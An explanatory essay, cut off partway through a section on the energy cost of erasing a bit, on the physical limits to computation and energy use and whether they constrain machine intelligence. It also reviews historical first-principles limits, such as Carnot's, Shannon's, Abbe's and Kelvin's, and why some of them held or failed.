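# Physical limits on computation, speed and energy, and whether they limit machine intelligence

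## What counts as a physical limit on a thinking machine

A computer is a physical object, and whatever it does takes time, space and energy. The laws of physics therefore limit how fast a machine can compute, how much it can store and how little energy it can use. Physicists and engineers have been working out these limits since the middle of the twentieth century. The same limits apply to a pocket calculator, a brain and an artificial intelligence, at least insofar as thinking is a kind of computing. Researchers disagree about how much they matter for machine intelligence. *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, by the AI researcher Dettmers, appeals to "the physical reality of computation" to argue that machines will not reach general human ability. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could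 still improve many billions of times over before reaching the limits.

People in this dispute often compare the brain's power use with AI's. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, contrasts with AI's far greater energy use. The largest AI data centre, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, can supply its computing hardware with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is about fifty million times the power of a brain, and more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average.

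That ratio needs careful handling, because Epoch AI's figure is an estimate of what the site can draw, and the actual draw may be lower. A data centre also runs many jobs at once, while a brain serves one person. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that all such comparisons are meaningful only when it is clear where the system ends and what is being counted. Still, physics does not require a gigawatt for human-level thought, because a three-pound brain does it on 20 watts. The data centre's power use therefore reflects how people currently build such machines and how much work they give them. Finding the actual physical minimum is harder and requires a few basic ideas.

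### Bits, joules and entropy

A bit is the smallest unit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Anything with two distinguishable states can store one. A logical operation takes one or more bits and produces new ones. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, while AND takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by the physicist Lloyd, explains that NOT, AND and an operation that copies a bit are enough to build every possible function from bits to bits.

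AI programs mostly do arithmetic, so engineers usually count floating-point operations, or FLOPs, instead of logical operations. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Each one takes hundreds or thousands of logical operations.

Energy is measured in joules, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one. A watt is one joule per second, so the brain uses 20 joules every second and a gigawatt data centre uses a billion. A chip's efficiency is therefore naturally measured in FLOP per joule, which Forethought puts at about 10^13 for current hardware. A gigawatt of such chips would do 10^13 × 10^9 = 10^22 FLOP per second.

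Numbers of this size are easiest to compare by their exponents. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^22 is three orders of magnitude above 10^19. Many of the gaps between present machines and their physical limits are six orders of magnitude or far more, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two or three makes little difference to the comparison.

Temperature matters because heat is random motion, and every part of a computer is subject to it. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy and equals 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, where kelvins count degrees from absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, kT is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. According to the IEC's *Boltzmann constant* (2020), an entry in the international electrical vocabulary, a particle in an ideal gas has an average kinetic energy of 3/2 kT. So kT is roughly the energy of the knocks that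 a small component receives from its surroundings. A switch with a barrier of only about kT between its two states would keep flipping by itself. Present chips operate far above that scale. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, each FLOP uses about 24 million kT.

The last idea is entropy. In computing, it is more useful to think of entropy as missing information than as the more familiar measure of disorder. *Physical Limits of Computing* (Frank, 2002) gives an example with three quantum spins, which behave here like tiny magnets that can each point up or down. They have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, so it takes three bits to describe them completely. Measuring the direction of the middle spin leaves four possible states. One bit is now known, and the two bits still unknown are the entropy.

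In general, if a system has N possible states and an observer has narrowed them down to M, the entropy is log2 M bits and the known information is log2(N/M) bits, which always add up to log2 N. When some states are likelier than others, Claude Shannon's formula gives the entropy as −Σ p log2 p, summed over the probabilities p of all the states. Physicists usually write S = k ln W, where W is the number of states still possible. This is the same quantity in units of energy per degree, and in those units one bit is k ln 2.

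Known information can turn into entropy when the observer loses track of it. But as long as the system's size and energy stay constant, the total of known information and entropy does not change, so information never vanishes. Frank defines temperature as the energy needed for each unit of added entropy, so pushing one bit of entropy into surroundings at temperature T also transfers at least kT ln 2 of energy to them. This is the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must release, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

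### Physical, design-bound and engineering limits

Some of the limits people describe are much firmer than others. A physical limit follows from accepted laws of physics and holds whatever the design of the machine. The speed of light is the clearest example. A processor running at 5 gigahertz ticks once every 200 picoseconds, and in that time light travels six centimetres. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, observes that this is already close to the size of a chip, and that signals in real wires are slower and cannot cross the whole chip within one tick. No new material can increase the distance light travels in a tick, but a designer can shrink the machine, slow its clock, or arrange the work so that distant parts rarely exchange results.

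A design-bound limit also follows from physics, but only for one kind of device. Conventional chips, for example, represent a bit by electric charge. Switching it takes energy, and the resulting heat restricts how many switches can flip at once in a given area. Bits can also be represented in other ways. Markov's examples include electron spin, the polarisation of light, superconducting currents and magnetic flux, all of which had found commercial uses by 2014. These alternatives have their own problems, but this limit does not apply to them.

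An engineering limit is set by what people can currently build, cool or pay for. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor that was physically possible, because it would have concentrated so much power in a small area that it needed awkward cooling. Intel and its competitors switched to putting several slower processor cores side by side. This saves energy because a circuit's power rises with its clock frequency and with the square of its voltage. Such limits can move quickly with enough money. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

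The technical literature doesn't always sort limits this way. Frank makes one distinction, between technology-independent and technology-specific limits. Markov's list of "fundamental" limits includes both the speed of light and the diffraction limit on printing fine patterns with light, which chipmakers had found ways around years earlier. A limit's label is therefore a poor guide to its strength, and it is better to look at what the limit assumes.

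### Secure, general and tight

A claimed limit matters little for real machines unless its premises are secure, it is general (no other design evades it), and it is tight (close enough to present machines to affect what they can do).

The physics behind these limits is well supported. Frank argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover every phenomenon that experimenters can reach. Going beyond the tested range means studying particle energies above a trillion electron volts and distances far smaller than a proton, where no foreseeable computer would operate. Frank allows that the theories might still turn out to be seriously wrong, and thinks that trying to reach the limits would be a good way to find out. That level of confidence seems right. When a claimed limit has a weak premise, it is more often an assumption about the machine than a law of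 physics.

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, show how this can happen. They argued that an AI well beyond human ability was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because it would need far more power than any nation generates. Their starting point was the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, whose computers drew about 270 kilowatts to simulate ten million neurons of mouse cortex in fine biological detail, and took more than eight hours over a single second of brain activity. Scaling this up to a human brain and correcting for the slowness, they put silicon at 2.7 × 10^13 times less efficient than the brain. They took the brain's power as 12 watts and asked for a machine three times as capable as one person:

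12 W × 2.7 × 10^13 × 3 ≈ 10^15 W

That is about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

The calculation depends on the premise that a machine with human intelligence must carry out as much computation as the neurons do, in something like their full complexity. Stiefel and Coggan defend this premise by arguing that clever algorithms are no substitute, and they restrict their conclusion to present computer architectures. But today's AI systems do not simulate biological neurons in this way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among these systems' achievements a proof that the equations of fluid flow, under an outside force, can break down in finite time. The New Carlisle site, the largest there is, has about a millionth of the power in Stiefel and Coggan's estimate. It is debatable whether such systems have general intelligence, but the 10^15 watts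 is an estimate for one method of building a mind, and physics does not require that method.

Lloyd's best-known result is of the opposite kind. It limits the speed of an "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how fast it can change, and Lloyd counts all the energy in the laptop's mass, given by E = mc². This yields a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 logical operations per second. The premises are about as secure as they could be. The result also holds for any architecture, because spreading the energy over more logic gates slows each gate in proportion and leaves the total unchanged.

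However, this limit places almost no constraint on anything people might build. The gigawatt of chips above manages 10^22 FLOP per second, 28 orders of magnitude less. Counting each FLOP as a thousand logical operations narrows the gap to 25 orders of magnitude, but the gap per kilogram is larger, because the data centre weighs far more than a kilogram. Lloyd gives two reasons for the gap. Almost all of an ordinary computer's energy is locked up in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing, and the machine uses billions of electrons to register a single bit. Lloyd also warns that nobody may ever reach the limit, however ingenious computer designers become.

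Markov considers such bounds "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". According to him, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could continue for another 150 years before reaching Lloyd's bound and 600 before reaching a similar one by the physicist Lawrence Krauss. In its roadmap at the time, the semiconductor industry expected Moore's law to last another 10 to 20 years, for reasons of technology and cost.

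A loose limit is still useful for measuring how much room for improvement is left, even when it doesn't constrain current machines. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* treats ceilings on the scale of the Landauer limit as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware", which seems a fair description. A loose limit can also become tight as machines improve, because the limit itself stays fixed. The speed of light was not a major concern for the designers of slow, room-sized computers, but on a modern chip it passes all three tests, and engineers have to plan around it.

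### What depends on the answer

AI can make only modest gains if it is already near its physical limits, however good it becomes at improving itself, but the gains could be extreme if those limits are remote. Forethought measures the room for growth in effective compute, which is the computing power in use multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. It estimates that effective compute could grow by about 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, and by about 32 with the sun's whole output. These estimates are rough and mix different kinds of evidence. Twelve of the orders of magnitude come from better software, where no law comparable to Landauer's exists and the estimate rests largely on a comparison with how efficiently people learn.

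How soon a limit matters depends on how fast computing grows as well as how far away the limit is. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because hardware improves 1.5 times, spending rises 2.5 times and algorithms become 3 times more efficient. At that rate, growth would reach a ceiling three orders of magnitude away within three years, and one 23 orders away by mid-century. The rate shouldn't be expected to hold that long. Genewein and colleagues themselves expect growth in a finite system to bend into an S-shape well before it runs away, though they leave open where the bend will come. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the main bottleneck of the coming decades will be thermodynamics and the Earth's finite capacity to absorb heat. How soon that happens depends partly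 on how much computation can be done per joule.

Estimates of what the distant future could contain also depend on computation per joule. The number of minds a civilisation could run on the light of one star is the star's power multiplied by the computation available per joule, divided by the computation each mind needs per second. If computation per joule could reach a million times today's level, the same starlight could run a million times as many minds.

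## Physical limits in engineering and science that held or failed

Scientists derived limits from first principles in other fields long before they did so for computers. Some of those limits still hold, but engineers, and in a few cases living cells, have exceeded others. Hindsight makes it possible to identify the premise each limit depended on and to ask whether a careful critic could have doubted it at the time.

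### Heat engines

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of coal mines and converted about 0.5% of the energy in its fuel into useful work. James Watt's improved engine of 1776 converted 2 to 3%, according to Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*. Nobody knew how much more efficient engines could become, or whether their efficiency had a limit. The French engineer Sadi Carnot took up that question in 1824 in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*.

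A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. Carnot imagined an ideal engine, free of friction, in which heat never flows between bodies at noticeably different temperatures. Such an engine is reversible, so it can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. If someone built an engine that got more work from the same heat, part of its output could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to where it started, with some work left over. The pair could then produce work for ever without consuming anything. Carnot called this "inadmissible" and concluded that no engine can beat a reversible one working between the same two temperatures. The limit depends only on those temperatures, not on whether the engine runs on steam, air or alcohol vapour.

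The formula that now carries Carnot's name came later. Kostic (2025), in *2024 'Key Reflections' on the 1824 Sadi Carnot's 'Réflexions'*, credits it to Lord Kelvin and Rudolf Clausius in the 1850s:

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tcold/Thot

The temperatures are in kelvins. The formula follows from entropy. An engine that takes in heat Q at temperature Thot also takes in entropy Q/Thot. It cannot destroy that entropy, so it must pass at least as much to the cold body, which requires giving up at least Q × Tcold/Thot of heat. Only the remainder can become work. In Carnot's own example, the two bodies were at 100 °C and 0 °C, or 373 and 273 kelvins, so even a perfect engine would turn only 1 − 273/373, or 27%, of the heat into work.

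The practical advice from Carnot's theory was to make the hot side hotter. Asimov Press' *Limit Thinking* notes that Rudolf Diesel gave the theory as the rationale for his engine, which reached 26% efficiency in its official test in February 1897 and 30% later that year. The largest marine diesels now reach just above 50%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Diesel Engine at 120*, and Powertrain International reports 53.09% for a Chinese truck engine in 2024. Power stations do better by using the exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. The record for such a plant is 64.2%, at Keadby-2 in England, as Kelsall reports in *Siemens' large gas turbine breaks world record for combined cycle efficiency*. The gas entering a turbine of this class is at roughly 1,600 °C, or 1,870 kelvins. With surroundings at 290 kelvins, the Carnot limit is about 84%, so the most efficient heat engine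 in the world reaches about three quarters of its limit.

No heat engine has exceeded Carnot's limit in two hundred years, even though he was wrong about what heat is. Like most of his contemporaries, he thought it was an indestructible fluid called caloric, which drove an engine by falling from hot to cold as water drives a mill wheel. Kostic points out that this was a reasonable mistake, because engines of the day turned less than 5% of their heat into work, so the heat going in and the heat coming out were equal within the accuracy of measurement. Carnot had doubts, and wrote in a footnote that the theory of heat needed "the most careful examination". When the caloric theory collapsed in the 1840s, the limit survived because his argument relied mainly on the impossibility of perpetual motion. Kelvin and Clausius had to repair the argument. In their version, an engine that exceeded the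 limit could be used to move heat from cold to hot without any work, and they took the impossibility of that as a new law, the second law of thermodynamics.

Carnot's limit applies only to machines that receive their energy as heat. A fuel cell makes electricity directly from a chemical reaction, so the formula doesn't apply to it. In *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* (2025), a professor of energy systems puts the accepted ceiling for thermal power plants at about 65%, and a German fuel-cell plant running on biogas reaches 74.2%. Carnot's result is therefore a physical limit on heat engines, but a design-bound limit on getting electricity from fuel.

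### Noisy channels

In the 1940s telephone engineers were fighting static, distortion and cross-talk without any measure of how much of a message got through. It seemed natural that fewer errors must mean slower sending. Claude Shannon, then at Bell Laboratories, showed in 1948 that this is not so. Every noisy channel has a capacity, C, in bits per second. Below that rate a good enough code can make errors as rare as anyone likes, and above it no code can. For a channel of bandwidth B (the range of frequencies it carries, in cycles per second, or hertz), with signal power S and random noise of power N,

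C = B log2(1 + S/N)

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 3,000 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of 3,000 × log2(3,001), or about 34,700 bits per second.

*Communication in the Presence of Noise* (Shannon, 1949) explains why geometrically. A signal lasting T seconds is fully described by 2BT measurements of its height. With those measurements as coordinates, the signal is a single point in a space of 2BT dimensions. Noise shifts the point to somewhere in a small ball around its true position, so the receiver can reliably tell two messages apart only if their balls don't overlap. All the received signals lie within one large ball with a radius proportional to √(S + N), while each noise ball has a radius proportional to √N. In 2BT dimensions, volume grows as the radius to the power 2BT, so the large ball has room for at most ((S + N)/N)^BT small ones. The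 base-2 logarithm of that number is the number of bits the signal can carry, and dividing by T gives the formula.

Shannon also proved that almost any long code chosen at random comes close to this packing. Such codes were impractical because the receiver would have to compare the received signal with every possible message, and the number of messages doubles with each extra bit. The search for usable codes took about half a century. Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, measure the progress in decibels, a scale on which 3 decibels is a factor of two and 10 decibels a factor of ten. Sending bits without a code, at one error per 100,000 bits, takes 7.8 decibels more power than Shannon's minimum, or six times as much.

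In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which came within 0.7 decibels of the minimum power, or about 17% above it. The sender encodes the message twice, the second time with its bits in scrambled order. The receiver has a decoder for each version, and the two correct each other by passing their estimates of each bit back and forth over many rounds. Many specialists didn't believe the result. Costello and Forney recall a common reaction: "It can't be true; they must have made a 3 dB error". Other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

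Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes came even closer to the limit. Each bit takes part in several simple checks, and the decoder passes probabilities between bits and checks. Robert Gallager had invented these codes by 1962, but they were too complex for the computers of the time, and researchers forgot them for over thirty years. *On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (Chung, Forney and colleagues, 2001) presents one that in theory, at extremely long lengths, comes within 0.0045 decibels of the limit, or about 0.1% in power. In a simulation with blocks of ten million bits, a related code came within 0.04 decibels, or about 1%.

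Nobody has exceeded the Shannon limit, and nobody will, because it follows from a theorem about any channel with a given bandwidth, signal power and random noise. The sceptics of 1993 accepted the theorem but underestimated how close to the limit anyone could get with a modest amount of computing. Engineers cannot use the theorem to determine whether real equipment has the bandwidth and noise that people assume.

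### Hulls and telephone lines

A boat moving through water raises a wave, and the length of its hull limits how fast it can go before it has to climb that wave. The usual formula gives a 27-metre America's Cup yacht a top speed of about 24 kilometres an hour. The formula still holds for a hull in the water, but Cosmos' *Human ingenuity demolishes historical barriers* reports that a later generation of Cup boats averaged nearly 75 kilometres an hour because they rise out of the water on hydrofoils.

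Something similar happened with data on telephone lines. The best modems of the mid-1990s sent 33,600 bits per second, which people believed was near the theoretical maximum, according to Hackaday's *Why 56k Modems Relied on Digital Phone Lines* (2025). Linux Journal's *Internet Connections With the 56Kbps Modems* used Shannon's formula to put the maximum at about 35,000. Then in September 1996 two manufacturers announced modems that would run at up to 56,000. A mailing-list subscriber who had heard of an absolute limit around 40,000 asked, "Has Shannon been proven wrong, or what?" (quoted in Hardy, 1996, *Re: 56 kbps modems*). In *Can X2 modems possibly work?*, Saltzer (1997) set MIT students much the same puzzle.

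Shannon's theorem still held, but the telephone network had changed. By then a line was analogue only between the house and the local exchange. The exchange measured the incoming voltage 8,000 times a second and rounded each measurement to one of 256 levels. Each level takes 8 bits, so the digital network behind the exchange carried 64,000 bits per second for each call. The rounding acted as noise, which set the limit of 35,000 bits per second. An internet provider with a digital connection to the network could avoid the rounding by choosing the levels directly, and the exchange then turned them into voltages for the customer. This removed the main source of noise from data sent to the customer, but data sent from the customer was still rounded at first.

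The next increase came from the other term in the formula, the bandwidth. The engineer Alan Finkel, who wrote the Cosmos article, was taught as a student that copper telephone wires could not carry signals above about 5,000 cycles per second, and for a long time the standard speed was 9,600 bits per second. The same wires later delivered 10 million bits per second. Much of the supposed limit had come from equipment that passed only the frequencies needed for speech. Broadband modems bypass that equipment and use frequencies of a million cycles per second and more, which copper carries quite well over a few kilometres.

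The limit rested on the assumption that "the line" meant the whole voice connection, including its filters and rounding, and that assumption failed. Engineers had the evidence to question it, because American telephone companies had been sending 1.5 million bits per second over pairs of copper wires since 1962, using repeaters to restore the signal. People who repeated the limit as a fact about copper had forgotten that the calculation was for the whole voice connection.

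### Microscopes

In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe worked out how far apart two details must be for a light microscope to separate them. Light is a wave, so a lens cannot focus it to a perfect point, and the smallest separation is

d = λ/(2n sin θ)

where λ is the wavelength, n is the refractive index of the medium between specimen and lens, and θ is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens collects. In the best lenses n sin θ is about 1.4. With green light of 550 nanometres, this gives roughly 200 nanometres, which is enough to see a bacterium but far too coarse for proteins a few nanometres across.

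Electron microscopes went below this in the 1930s by replacing light with electrons, which have a much shorter wavelength. But electron microscopes need a vacuum and generally cannot look at living cells, so for biologists Abbe's limit remained important until the end of the century. It depended on a less obvious premise, that everything in view shines at the same time. In 1994 Stefan Hell proposed a way around it for specimens labelled with fluorescent dye. One laser beam makes a small spot of dye glow. A second beam, shaped like a ring, forces the molecules around the edge of the spot to give up their energy early, so that only those in the middle are left shining. The resolution becomes

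d = λ/(2n sin θ √(1 + I/Is))

where I is the intensity of the ring-shaped beam and Is depends on the dye. If I is a hundred times Is, the 200 nanometres shrink to 20.

A second method, which Eric Betzig and others demonstrated in 2006, switches on a few scattered molecules at a time. Each one still appears as a blur about 200 nanometres wide, but a computer can locate the centre of an isolated blur to within a small fraction of its width. The error is about the width divided by the square root of the number of photons, so 400 photons reduce it to about 10 nanometres. Later methods locate single molecules to within a few nanometres.

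Diffraction still occurs in both methods, but the user now knows in advance which molecules can be shining. Scientists could have partly foreseen this earlier. In 1928 the Irish scientist Edward Synge proposed another way around the limit, by holding a tiny aperture very close to the specimen, where Abbe's analysis doesn't apply. Albert Einstein's work of 1916 and 1917 had already introduced stimulated emission, the effect behind Hell's ring-shaped beam. But the method also needed lasers and suitable dyes, and a critic in 1930 could have identified the premise without having any idea how to remove it.

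### Solar cells

A solar cell contains a semiconductor with a band gap, the minimum energy that a photon must have to free an electron. Photons with less energy pass through unused, and any energy a photon has above the gap turns into heat. A wide gap therefore wastes red and infrared light, while a narrow one wastes most of the energy in blue light. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated that a cell with the best band gap could convert at most 30% of the energy in sunlight into electricity. They included the loss from light that the cell must emit, since anything that absorbs light also emits it. With the measured spectrum of sunlight, the limit is now put at 33.7%.

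The best solar cells with one light-absorbing layer have stayed just below 30% efficiency. Cells with several layers have exceeded the single-layer limit, because the top layer can absorb blue light and let red light through to a layer with a narrower band gap. By 2022 a three-layer cell had reached 39.5% in ordinary sunlight, and a four-layer cell had reached 47.6% under sunlight concentrated 665 times. The 47.6% figure slightly overstates the advantage of multiple layers, because concentrated light also raises the single-layer limit, to about 41% at most.

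The limit's restricted scope was clear when it was published. Shockley and Queisser named the kind of cell they analysed in their paper's title, and six years earlier, at a solar-energy conference, E. D. Jackson had suggested stacking layers. The limit looks general only when people shorten it to "the maximum efficiency of a solar cell".

Passing the old limit for solar cells also gained much less than in the other cases. Data rates on copper rose a thousandfold and microscopes improved by a factor of ten to a hundred, but in ordinary sunlight stacked cells exceed the old limit by only about a sixth, because other limits lie not far above it. A stack of infinitely many layers could reach about 68% efficiency in ordinary sunlight and 87% at full concentration. Above that is Carnot's limit, which is 95% for a sun at 5,800 kelvins and a cell at 300. Estimating how much room there is beyond a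 design-bound limit therefore requires knowing the next limit up.

### The age of the Earth

Other calculations failed because they left out a process already at work in nature. In the best-known example, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated a maximum age for the Earth. Many geologists of the time felt free to assume the Earth was as old as they liked. Kelvin thought this unscientific, because a hot planet loses heat and must have started with a finite amount.

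American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) sets out the method. Kelvin pictured an Earth that began uniformly hot, at about 3,900 °C, and then cooled through its surface. Heat from inside could reach the surface only by conduction, spreading through solid rock. The cold outer skin thickens as time passes, so the temperature rises less steeply with depth. After a time t, the gradient at the surface is

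gradient = ΔT/√(πκt)

where ΔT is the starting temperature difference and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Mines and boreholes showed a rise of about 36 °C per kilometre, and κ was about 37 square metres per year. Solving for the age gives

t = (3,900/0.036)²/(π × 37) ≈ 100 million years

Allowing for uncertainty in the measurements, Kelvin estimated that the Earth was between 24 and 400 million years old. He also calculated how long the Sun could have shone on the energy released as gravity pulled it together, and got no more than 100 million years. The two results seemed to confirm each other. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

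According to American Scientist, Kelvin's error was to assume that the Earth is rigid all the way down. Better measurements would not have corrected his estimate, since modern values in the same equation give 24 to 96 million years. John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, found the faulty assumption in 1894 and published his finding in *Nature* the next year, after failing to persuade Kelvin in private. If the deep interior can flow, even very slowly, hot rock rises and carries heat to the base of the crust. Heat from the whole interior then reaches the surface, and the temperature gradient stays steep for much longer. Perry found that if a solid lid 50 kilometres thick covered a well-stirred interior, the measured gradient was consistent with any age up to two or three billion years.

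Kelvin had evidence that the Earth's interior is rigid, because the tides show that at least its outer 1,500 kilometres are as stiff as steel. Perry answered that something can be stiff for hours and still flow over a billion years. He reminded Kelvin of cobbler's wax, which Kelvin himself used to demonstrate this by leaving bullets on a layer of it and letting them sink through over a year. Kelvin's reply, reprinted in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, concentrated on a different suggestion of Perry's, that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock, and cited new measurements against it. Those measurements did not rule out a flowing interior.

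Adding radioactivity to Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age would have left his answer almost unchanged, according to American Scientist. Radioactive decay supplies about half the heat now leaving the planet, but the sources are spread through 2,900 kilometres of mantle. In 100 million years, conduction can draw heat only from the outer 100 kilometres, which hold about 5% of the mantle's volume. Most accounts mistakenly attribute Kelvin's error to his ignorance of radioactivity, as Ernest Rutherford did from 1904 on. For the Sun, Kelvin did go wrong because of an unknown source of energy, which was nuclear fusion. No critic could have described fusion in the 1890s, although the geologist Thomas Chamberlin asked in 1899 whether atoms might contain great stores of energy. Kelvin himself had made his result conditional on there being no undiscovered source of heat.

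Perry showed the weakness in Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age in print at the time, using only the physics of the time, but his argument had little effect. He admired Kelvin and didn't press the point. Biologists welcomed the conclusion while admitting that they couldn't follow the reasoning, and geologists took it as proof that physicists should leave the Earth alone. The agreement between Kelvin's ages for the Earth and the Sun had also made him more confident, although each was wrong for a different reason.

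### How fast proteins find their place on DNA

Living cells have passed some calculated limits too. Cells control their genes with proteins that attach to particular short stretches of DNA. A protein reaches its site by diffusion, the random wandering of molecules in a liquid, and the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski had worked out in 1917 how often wandering particles meet. The greatest possible rate is

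k = 4πDa

where D measures how fast the particles spread out and a is how close they must come to each other. For a typical protein and a target half a nanometre in size, this gives about 200 million encounters per second at a concentration of one mole per litre. Asimov Press puts the limit that biochemists accepted at 100 million to a billion. In 1970, however, a laboratory measured about seven billion for the lac repressor, a protein that controls how bacteria digest milk sugar.

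Smoluchowski's formula assumes that the protein must hit the small target directly while diffusing in three dimensions. But a protein can also land nearby on the DNA and slide along it. If it slides along 50 base pairs before falling off, the target is in effect about 17 nanometres long rather than half a nanometre. By the late 1980s biochemists had concluded that proteins combine sliding along the DNA with hopping between strands, and in 2007 researchers watched fluorescent lac repressors do this.

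How much of the extra speed comes from sliding is debatable. The biochemist Stephen Halford argued in 2009 that the measured speed owed more to electrical attraction than to sliding. This attraction draws the protein and the DNA together faster than random wandering would. Either explanation involves an effect that the simple formula left out. Sliding was foreseeable, because in 1968, two years before the surprising measurement, Gerold Adam and Max Delbrück had published a general argument that molecules in cells could speed up their searches by moving along surfaces and lines.

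### How accurately cells can copy

A cell building a protein has to pick the right amino acid out of twenty at every step, and some of them are very alike. Suppose that the right one binds more tightly than a wrong one by an energy ΔE. If the process is at equilibrium, so that every step runs backwards as often as forwards, the share of errors can't be lower than about

e^(−ΔE/kT)

where kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. A difference of 4.6 kT, for instance, allows one error in a hundred. When the physicist John Hopfield compared such estimates with real cells in the early 1970s, cells turned out to be about a thousand times more accurate than equilibrium allowed, as Asimov Press recounts.

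Hopfield proposed in 1974 that cells use energy to increase accuracy, a process he called kinetic proofreading. After a molecule binds, the enzyme uses chemical fuel to push it into a second state, from which it can still fall off. This gives the enzyme a second test, which a wrong molecule that passed the first is likely to fail. If each test lets through one error in a hundred, the two together let through one in ten thousand. The fuel is essential because it makes the step between the tests effectively one-way. Without it, wrong molecules could enter the second state directly and skip the first test.

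Proofreading does not violate the laws of thermodynamics. The formula is correct for a system at equilibrium, but applying it to a living cell wrongly assumed that the cell is at equilibrium. Critics had good reason to doubt that assumption, because a cell at equilibrium is dead. In 1966 Anne Baldwin and Paul Berg had also found direct evidence against it, an enzyme that destroys a wrong product before passing it on. More accurate copying is slower and takes more energy, and researchers have since looked for the limits on that trade-off.

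### Which premises gave way

The limits that failed nearly always did so because they described the system wrongly. People mistook the limit of the voice network for the limit of the wire, or assumed that a stiff planet could never flow. The mathematics contained no mistakes, and hardly any of the limits failed because an accepted law of physics was false. The age of the Sun is the only clear case in which the answer had to wait for new physics.

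Carnot and Shannon also each considered a very broad class of machines and showed that exceeding the limit would lead to an impossibility: perpetual motion for Carnot, and more distinguishable signals than the signal space can hold for Shannon. Abbe, Kelvin, and Shockley and Queisser calculated how a particular arrangement behaves. Such a calculation can be correct and still not apply to other arrangements. Stiefel and Coggan's estimate that a superhuman AI would need 10^15 watts is of this second kind, as was the idea, often attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that every step of a computation must use a minimum amount of energy. Lloyd's maximum speed for a kilogram of matter is closer to the first kind.

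In most of these cases, someone had pointed to the weak premise before the limit became well known or soon after. Historians remember the objections that turned out to be right, though, and for each of those there were probably many that led nowhere, so this pattern shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, Kelvin's calculation could have been checked without knowing the answer. His evidence that the Earth is rigid came from tides, which rise and fall within a day, and he applied it to a period of 100 million years. Anyone who compared the premise with the evidence could have seen that the evidence covered only a tiny part of that range.

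Working counterexamples are more convincing than arguments of this sort. Biochemists changed their minds about diffusion and accuracy because measurements showed proteins doing better than the supposed limit. Similarly, the human brain runs on 20 watts, which makes it a counterexample to claims that thinking requires more than that.

### Why there is no failure rate

These cases are not a fair enough sample to show that most limits derived from first principles eventually fail. They are well known because something surprising happened in them, and people retell them to make a point. Limits that engineers respect every working day without incident are rarely written about. Cosmos collected broken barriers for an article about human ingenuity, and Asimov Press picked cases in which thinking about limits had been fruitful.

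The count would also depend on arbitrary choices. Carnot's limit is a success for heat engines, but someone counting limits on getting electricity from fuel could list it as a failure. Kelvin's work could count as one failure or two. Repeated forecasts of the end of chip scaling would add several more failures, and the disputed two-week limit on weather forecasting could count as either a success or a failure. Even the successes are provisional if they depend on physics as well as mathematics.

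Measuring how often such limits fail would require a list drawn up in advance, such as every limit in the standard engineering textbooks of 1950, and a record of what happened to each one, including the uninteresting cases. The resulting rate would still combine theorems about all communication channels with rules of thumb about ship hulls. It would be of little use in judging a particular limit on computing until someone had checked whether that limit was more like a theorem or a rule of thumb.

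## The energy cost of erasing a bit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that the unavoidable energy loss in computing comes from steps that discard information. An older argument says that every step must use roughly kT of energy, because thermal noise would drown out a weaker signal. Landauer pointed out that a signal may need that much energy, but the machine could recover it afterwards.

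### Two valleys and one push

A ball that can rest in either of two valleys with a hill between them can represent a bit. The ball stands for 0 in the left valley and 1 in the right. Resetting the bit means making the ball end up on the right, wherever it started.

An operator who knows where the ball is can do this without any net use of energy. If the ball is already on the right, there is nothing to do. If it is on the left, the operator pushes it up the hill and then holds it back on the way down, which recovers all the energy used in the push. But a computer applies the same push to every bit, rather than choosing between these two routines based on the data.

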